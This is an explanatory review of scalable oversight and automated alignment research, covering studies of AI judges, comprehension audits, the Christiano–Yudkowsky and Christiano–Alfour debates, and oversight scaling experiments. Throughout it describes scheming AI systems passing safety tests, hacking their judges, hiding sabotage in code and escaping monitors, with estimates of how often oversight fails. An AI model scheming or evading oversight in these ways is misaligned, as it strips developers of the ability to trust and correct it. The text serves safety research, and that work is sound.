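The AI reviewers' stated clues for recognising AI plans included exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step for managing risk. The scoring guide gave marks for specifying tools and addressing risks, so the AI plans may have gained points just by covering every item. People using the same guide did not favour the AI plans. The size of the bias is uncertain because there were only eight human plans, but a company that let AI models choose between human and AI proposals could end up favouring the AI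 ones for their style.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that experts rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. That is a reason to read AI proposals, but a novel idea can still fail when tried.

Agreement rates can be misleadingly high when one decision is much more common than the other. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic methods with a committee's decisions on 959 proposals to an Indian national research programme. A language model agreed with the committee on 71.7% of them, but a program that rejected everything would have agreed on 66.3%, because the committee rejected 636 of the proposals. A simple method based on keywords chosen for the programme agreed on 80.9%.

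The language model rejected 175 of the 323 proposals that the committee had selected, while the keyword method rejected 68. At this stage of screening, wrongly rejecting a proposal is the worse mistake, because later reviewers can turn down a weak proposal but will never see a rejected one. Wrongly accepting a plan to build a powerful AI, however, would be worse than wrongly rejecting one.

The study is weak evidence about what the best models could do. The task was to decide whether proposals fitted the programme's priorities, not whether the research was good. The researchers had also added strict exclusion rules to the language model's method.

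| Comparison | Agreement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues: researchers with each other, before discussion | 53% | 50% (chance) |
| Baig and colleagues: researchers with each other, on the benchmark | 77% | 50% (chance) |
| Baig and colleagues: Fable 5 with researchers, on the benchmark | 60% | 50% (chance) |
| Nagarajappa and colleagues: language model with committee | 71.7% | 66.3% (reject everything) |
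| Nagarajappa and colleagues: keywords with committee | 80.9% | 66.3% (reject everything) |

### Mistakes that survive review

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, examines what could go wrong if a company followed a plan like Leike's for several generations of AI. Each generation would help people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. It gives four main reasons why mistakes in AI-generated research may be harder to find than mistakes in human research.

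The optimisation pressure discussed earlier leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Human researchers are unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer may not check for it.

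AI research may also come to depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns found in enormous amounts of data. Christiano's imagined particle accelerator posed the same problem.

The last difficulty is that AI systems can share blind spots, as can their reviewers, and this can make many pieces of research wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

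Suppose a scheming AI has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the tests is false, in which case a scheming AI would pass every one. Its chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%. A reviewer who checked each test separately might find nothing wrong.

Scientists have often believed false theories for a long time. In the 19th century, most physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's work persuaded them otherwise. Scientists correct such mistakes by testing ideas and discarding those that fail. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a company wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe, the AI may do serious harm before anyone finds the mistake.

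They see problems with both of the main remedies. One is to train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't. For instance, an AI that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training won't help. The other remedy is to break a difficult judgement into easier ones, as in debate. Experts will still disagree about some of the smaller questions, such as how much one experiment reveals about a more powerful AI. Existing methods also have no good way of combining answers that may be wrong for the same reason.

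One of the proposed experiments would test AI-assisted judges directly. One team would instruct an AI to hide errors in a body of research, and another team would look for them with AI help. The results would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review.

### Making people explain the work

The volume of AI-generated research makes all these difficulties worse because reviewers have less time for each piece. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. According to company figures they cite, AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task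 from a general request while a person supervised.

People who rely on AI may also understand less of what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library understood its concepts less well and were less able to read and debug code.

Their October 2026 proposal is to make the people responsible for a piece of research show that they understand it. Independent auditors choose an experiment, a change to a training method or another substantial piece of work, and study it before calling a meeting. Those responsible then explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, much as a student defends a thesis. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. No one has to know everything, but someone must be able to answer questions about each important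 aspect. The auditors give little notice because they want to know what those responsible understood when they accepted the work, not what they can learn in time for the meeting.

If the group fails, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until its staff understand the work properly. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release systems and the company withdraws the affected releases.

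The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a fraction f of the work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Random audits on this scale can reveal a general loss of understanding, but they wouldn't reliably catch one particular flawed project. If a company produced 1,000 pieces of work, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of including any given one, so the auditors would also choose work for its importance or because of warning signs.

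Comprehension audits would help most with the volume of AI research and with arguments that nobody can follow, since they would stop a company from relying on such arguments unexamined. But people can understand research and still be wrong about it. A team could explain all ten of the imagined safety papers perfectly and never question the theory behind them. The audits also don't require people to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field already knows, and a safety assessment may depend on such an explanation.

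### Starting with what experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest, and that developers should automate that part first. Some of this easier-to-judge research aims to improve a measurable quantity, such as how rarely a model cheats. Much of the rest of it resembles ordinary experimental science. It has no single score, but researchers can test an interpretation by checking its predictions, and people have a fairly good record of judging such work.

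He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which includes overall safety strategies and theories about AI systems that nobody can yet test. Reviewers can only think and argue about it, and people have a much weaker record of judging similar work in philosophy and politics.

Carlsmith suggests using automated experimental research to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. AIs doing this work could test many forms of AI-assisted review, study how models behave on tasks unlike those in their training, and examine models' internal workings. These AIs would only have to match top human experts, so people would not yet need a way to judge a superintelligence's work.

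Judges can also consider how the research came about. People trust a colleague's paper partly because they have reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Similar evidence about an AI would have to come from testing its behaviour in many situations and inspecting its internal workings. Such evidence matters more as the work becomes harder to judge. A scheming AI could interfere with this evidence, for example by behaving well in tests, so Carlsmith considers detecting and preventing scheming especially important.

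He also expects commercial incentives to help. Companies want to automate biology and other sciences where results can be hard to judge, so they will invest in better ways of judging those results. But he acknowledges that mistakes in those fields may be less dangerous, and that the methods could arrive too late for alignment research.

Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly over how much difficult judgement the first stage requires. Bowkis and colleagues say that even simple-looking experiments involve many choices, such as which behaviour to test for and how to interpret a result. Carlsmith agrees that the case for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the first human-level AI researcher won't require any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test.

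The proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues were all for experimental research, and researchers still disagreed about which were best. This supports the concern about difficult choices but doesn't refute Carlsmith, because running an experiment can provide evidence that isn't in the proposal. When experiments need few resources, a company could run several rival ones instead of relying on reviewers to pick the best. It could not do that with experiments that need enormous amounts of computing power, as some tests of new training methods might.

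Carlsmith also warns that the plan could fail for practical reasons. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train an AI on. Even an AI as good as the top experts would be of little use if companies gave it too little computing power, or too little time to work before they built something more dangerous.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics avoids many of these difficulties when an AI writes its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, that a program can check. Bowkis and colleagues mention convincing but false proofs among the errors AI models have made, and Lean would reject those. Lean can also check a proof that uses strange ideas or is too long for anyone to read.

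People still have to check the statement, where a small slip can make a proof worthless. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If somebody carelessly translated this into Lean as "there is a pair of primes that differ by two", 3 and 5 would be enough to prove it. Lean would accept this correct but uninteresting proof.

Mistakes in a statement can be much harder to see than this. When Lean works with natural numbers, which can't be negative, it treats 3 minus 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician can mean something different in Lean. If the same AI both translates and proves a statement, and its reward depends only on whether the proof passes, its training favours translations that are easy to prove. The judge should therefore check the statement independently, along with any new definitions it uses. That still takes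 expertise, but usually far less work than checking the proof.

Little alignment research can take this form yet, because nobody knows how to express "this AI will not deceive people" as a precise mathematical statement. In his interview with Filan, Leike hoped that automated researchers might eventually find a training method that comes with formal guarantees. A program could then check the proof, but people would have to decide whether the guarantee covered what they meant by a safe AI.

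## How far ahead of its judges can an AI be?

An AI that makes proposals can be far more able than any person but only slightly more able than a person working with good AI systems. Judging depends on the second gap, which throttling and AI help both narrow. Christiano hoped to keep this gap small at every stage by having each generation of AI help people judge the next. The limited evidence suggests that oversight mostly fails when the gap is large, and that dividing a large gap into small steps helps only if the task favours the judge. As of early 2026, leading safety researchers agreed that nobody had tried such methods on an AI better than people at nearly everything.

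### Raising the judge and the AI together

Christiano's approval-directed agent can do no better than the less capable of Arthur, the AI, and Hugh, its overseer. His answer is to improve both in parallel, starting with a person and an AI that is weaker than people. One version of this plan, called iterated amplification, works as follows:

1. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a weak AI, giving each copy part of the work.
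2. The developer trains a new AI to do alone, and faster, what the person and the copies did together.
3. The person gets copies of the new AI as helpers, and the process repeats.

The judge in each round is a person with many copies of the best AI that people already trust. This team should be slightly more able than the AI in training, even when the person alone would be far less able. Christiano once gave the example of building a safe AI with an IQ of 199 before trying to build one with an IQ of 200. Developers then never have to judge a system far more able than any they trust, but they must ensure that every step preserves what made the previous AI trustworthy.

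Christiano made a related point to Yudkowsky in the discussion below Arbital's article *Task-directed AGI*. The article is about "genies", AI systems that carry out limited tasks on human orders. A genie relies on people's ability to tell which short-term plans will serve their long-term aims. Christiano argued that "human ability" here should mean the ability of "humans working in concert with other genies". He called this a key fact and didn't think it should be controversial.

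But consulting people about everything would take a lot of human effort. Christiano warned that this effort can grow exponentially if people need AI advice to make a decision and the AI advisers need human decisions in turn. If each decision depends on three others, five layers of decisions add up to 363 consultations. He therefore wanted the AI to predict what people would say and ask them only occasionally.

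### A search for the judge's mistakes

Yudkowsky's main objection was that a powerful search for plans people will approve may find one they approve by mistake. The AI would correctly predict that the person would say yes, "but this proposal actually kills you". Christiano had addressed a different kind of error, in which the AI mispredicts people. He had argued that these errors would mostly be harmless, because an AI doesn't need a deep understanding of human values to know that people won't order their own deaths.

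Christiano partly agreed. He thought an AI could learn to recognise most instructions that people would strongly object to, but agreed that something might go wrong if another process searched for plans this AI would fail to flag. He said such a search should never happen. But training a proposer on a judge's ratings can come close to such a search.

Christiano then defended a narrower claim about two versions of an AI. The first consults a person, while the second usually predicts the person's answer and asks only occasionally. Christiano argued that the second version would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the first version would have failed too. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but doubted that the AI systems worth building would predict people reliably enough at the most critical moments.

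He also worried that small errors could add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of a project. A model that always predicts the person's most likely response will be right in 99% of rounds but will never raise the objection. Over 100 rounds, the person would have a 63% chance of raising it at least once. A developer who replaces human judges with a model of them to save time could miss a vital objection in the same way.

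The narrower claim doesn't answer the original objection, because it assumes an AI that is already safe when people are involved. Christiano described it as about one step out of ten in his approach. He suspected that the two men's practical disagreements came more from differences in how they did research than in how optimistic they were.

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the subject in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which prints Yudkowsky's 2018 criticisms with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines judges with an IQ of 90 who each work for one day. He would expect a much smarter system trained to get high ratings from them to "hack" them, because such people "are not secure systems". Adding more judges might not help if none of them understood the whole plan, since good people can each carry out one small step of a computer program without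 knowing that the program does harm.

Christiano agreed that a team of well-meaning members can carry out a harmful search. His plan works only if the team can become more capable without such a search. He thought whether it could depended on how well people can divide difficult thinking into parts, and he wanted to settle the question by experiment.

Hidden side effects are another problem. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Christiano proposed having an overseer smarter than the AI examine its actions, with some access to its internal workings, and using other methods to look for situations in which the AI might behave badly. He thought both would be hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

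He was encouraged by AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go by repeatedly learning to imitate a stronger version of itself. The stronger version was the current program given more time to search. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go determine who has won, which keeps the training aimed at winning. If nobody can test the proposals, a series of judges has no such outside check, and each generation could pass a mistaken standard to the next.

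Yudkowsky concluded that the plan would work only for someone who already had a safe superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much funding as he could use. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real and said nobody was claiming to have solved the problem. Neither had measurements of how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows.

### Rating the overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to provide such measurements in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which one AI tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In Mafia, for example, one player secretly eliminates villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to expel. Models played both roles, so the researchers could see how overseers did against opponents of many different strengths.

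Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player who is 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time. To measure general ability, they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines for how skill in each role rose with general ability, and used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an AI 400 points ahead of it in general ability.

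| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer | Improves detection more than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two AI debaters | Improves judging, but not the debaters' success | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Improves sabotage more than detection | 10.0% |
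| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Improves monitoring, but hardly improves escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. At this distance, oversight did not work reliably in any of the games. The estimates are also generous in assuming that the overseer can use the best number of intermediate steps. For example, it might first check an AI that is 200 points ahead, then use that AI to check the strongest one.

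The result for hidden faults may be too pessimistic. More capable models were better at producing sabotaged programs that ran properly and gave the wrong output when triggered. But among programs that met those conditions, those written by more capable models were no more likely to escape notice. Once a model nearly always produces a working fault, it has little room left to improve in this way, but the fitted line keeps rising.

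All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from a small Llama model to an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, so a 400-point gap is about one and a half times the largest gap the researchers could observe. They tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for several steps. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. The models deceived their overseers because the researchers told them to. Every overseer was an AI, so the figures don't show how a person would do, with or without help.

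### When small steps help

A simplified version of the calculation shows when it is worth dividing a large gap into steps. Let G be the gap in general ability, in rating points, and let A be the advantage that the task gives the overseer. If A is 400, for example, the overseer has an even chance against an AI that is 400 points more able. The chance that one step of oversight succeeds is:

1 / (1 + 10^((G − A)/400))

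If the developer divides the gap into n equal steps, each step has a gap of G/n. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the chance for one step multiplied by itself n times. For a total gap of 400 points, the results are:

| Overseer's advantage | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

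When the overseer has no advantage, even an AI of equal ability gets past it half the time, so smaller steps only add chances to fail. With an advantage of 400 points, two steps are better than one because each is much easier, but with four steps the extra chances to fail cancel most of the gain. Christiano's plan therefore needs tasks in which judging is clearly easier than deceiving the judge, and smaller steps can't make up for a lack of such tasks.

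By the same formula, throttling the proposer to make it 100 points less able has the same effect in a single step as giving the judge help worth 100 points. If both G and A start at 400, either change raises the chance of success from 50% to 64%. With two steps, throttling the final AI by 100 points raises the chance from 58% to 65%, while help worth 100 points at each step raises it to 72%, because the help counts in full at every step and throttling reduces each of the two gaps by only 50 points. Throttling also makes the proposer less useful. But the calculation assumes that the helper is honest and that the proposer hasn't learned what the helper misses.

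Even a 94% success rate is poor if a single failure could be disastrous. Engels and colleagues point out that the risk accumulates when developers repeat the process. After 11 independent attempts at 94%, the chance that none has failed is only about half.

The formula is too pessimistic when people can notice that a step has failed and try again, but too optimistic when one failure makes others more likely. For example, if an AI with a hidden flaw passes the first check and then oversees the second, the flaw may spread to the next AI.

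### Can the supervising AI learn what the planner learns?

Dividing the gap into steps works only if each new AI also makes a better overseer. Christiano discussed this in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. In Christiano's basic scheme, people use AI assistants to evaluate a random sample of an AI's decisions, and training rewards the decisions they rate highly. If the AI gets a low reward for any action it knows people would reject on reflection, training should favour an AI that tries to act well. He saw two main ways this could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the AI might behave well only until it had a chance to pursue its own goals.

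Alfour responded with a thought experiment about the evaluations. Suppose people and a supervising AI can judge plans only one day ahead, and a planning AI learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that will eventually be disastrous. The supervisors approve it because they can't predict that far ahead.

Christiano asked how the planner had gained this ability, and why the supervising AI couldn't gain it the same way. In his arrangement, the two are parts of one neural network and learn from the same experience. The planner gets a reward when people, with the supervisor's help, approve of a plan's likely consequences. The supervisor gets one when people judge its answers about those consequences accurate. If the planner uses a calculator or runs an experiment, the supervisor sees the result too. Alfour suggested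 that the planner might search the internet for teaching techniques and try ten before finding one that worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor could use the same technique to understand the planner's proposals.

In this scheme, the supervisor's predictions only have to be as accurate as the planner's own beliefs, including those the planner never puts into words. Christiano argued that training could always produce a supervisor that reports those beliefs, and would produce a different one only if it scored better. But people do the scoring, and they may prefer an answer that only sounds right. Christiano said that his own research concentrated on cases where the planner understands something and the supervisor doesn't use that understanding.

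The experiments by Engels and colleagues give some support to Alfour's worry. The same models played both roles, but greater general ability made them better at sabotaging programs more than it made them better at detecting sabotage. So an AI may not be equally good at both jobs, even with the same knowledge. However, Christiano's scheme would train the models as overseers, which the researchers had not done.

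Alfour later became more concerned about larger systems that the planner might become part of. The planner might write its own successor, or rely on so many outside tools that most of the important thinking happened elsewhere. Inspecting the planner's beliefs would then reveal much less. Christiano thought this only postponed the question. He argued that if people can align the first AI, it can help align the next, so Alfour would still have to explain why the next step was so hard. Alfour pointed out that AI systems change much faster than human cultures do, and Christiano answered that AIs would also find solutions faster.

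Christiano conceded that an AI with only a pencil and paper could think in ways that differ in kind from what happens inside its network. In principle, the network and the pencil and paper together could deliberately take power from humanity without the network itself representing that fact. The two agreed that this was probably their main disagreement, but ran out of time to resolve it.

### Work that people can still follow

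In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic asked whether developers had yet had to oversee systems smarter than themselves, and answered "no, not really". Reviewers sometimes needed AI help to read the records of what a model had done, but only because the records were so long. As long as a person can tell from the record whether something went wrong, developers can correct the fault and check again. They can't do this when a model's faults are too subtle for anyone to recognise.

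Leike, who now works at Anthropic, was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), but he agreed that developers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. Once they can't, he expects training to feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on how to oversee difficult tasks without clear criteria, but made little progress. He still hopes to get around the problem by building a human-level AI researcher first.

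Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a similar view from Ryan Greenblatt. Basic methods for overseeing more capable AI had worked better than he expected, but he thought "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are far beyond human ability.

AI has advanced a great deal since these assessments and now outperforms people in parts of mathematics. That lead is only a partial test of assisted judging, because a program can check many of the proofs, but it shows that an AI can overtake its judges in one field at a time. A company's staff may therefore be far behind the AI on some proposals while still able to follow most of its other work. AI systems are already so persuasive that they may surpass their judges at arguing for a plan before they surpass them at making one.

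Researchers have no fully satisfactory way to imitate a much larger gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a weak language model may make a poor stand-in for a human judge because it may be unable to follow the arguments at all. Choosing a task is also difficult, because ordinary human feedback works well enough if the task is too easy, and current AI systems can't learn from the training if it is too hard. Christiano told Alfour that language models may behave well under a deliberately weak overseer because they have absorbed human standards from the text they learn from. Their failures might then appear only above human level, where the experiment couldn't reveal them.

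Hubinger favours experiments on models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can check an overseer's verdict even when the overseer cannot. This would help them compare oversight methods before they have to rely on one, though a fault designed by people may be easier to find than one a more capable AI developed by itself.

The Google DeepMind researchers rely on AI improving without large, sudden jumps, so they can test their methods on each generation before the next arrives. They think a single leap from today's chatbots to an AI that could do all economically valuable work would very likely bring a major unforeseen problem. But they don't assume progress will be slow. If AI systems take over much of AI research, there could be less time to test each generation even if the steps between generations stay small.
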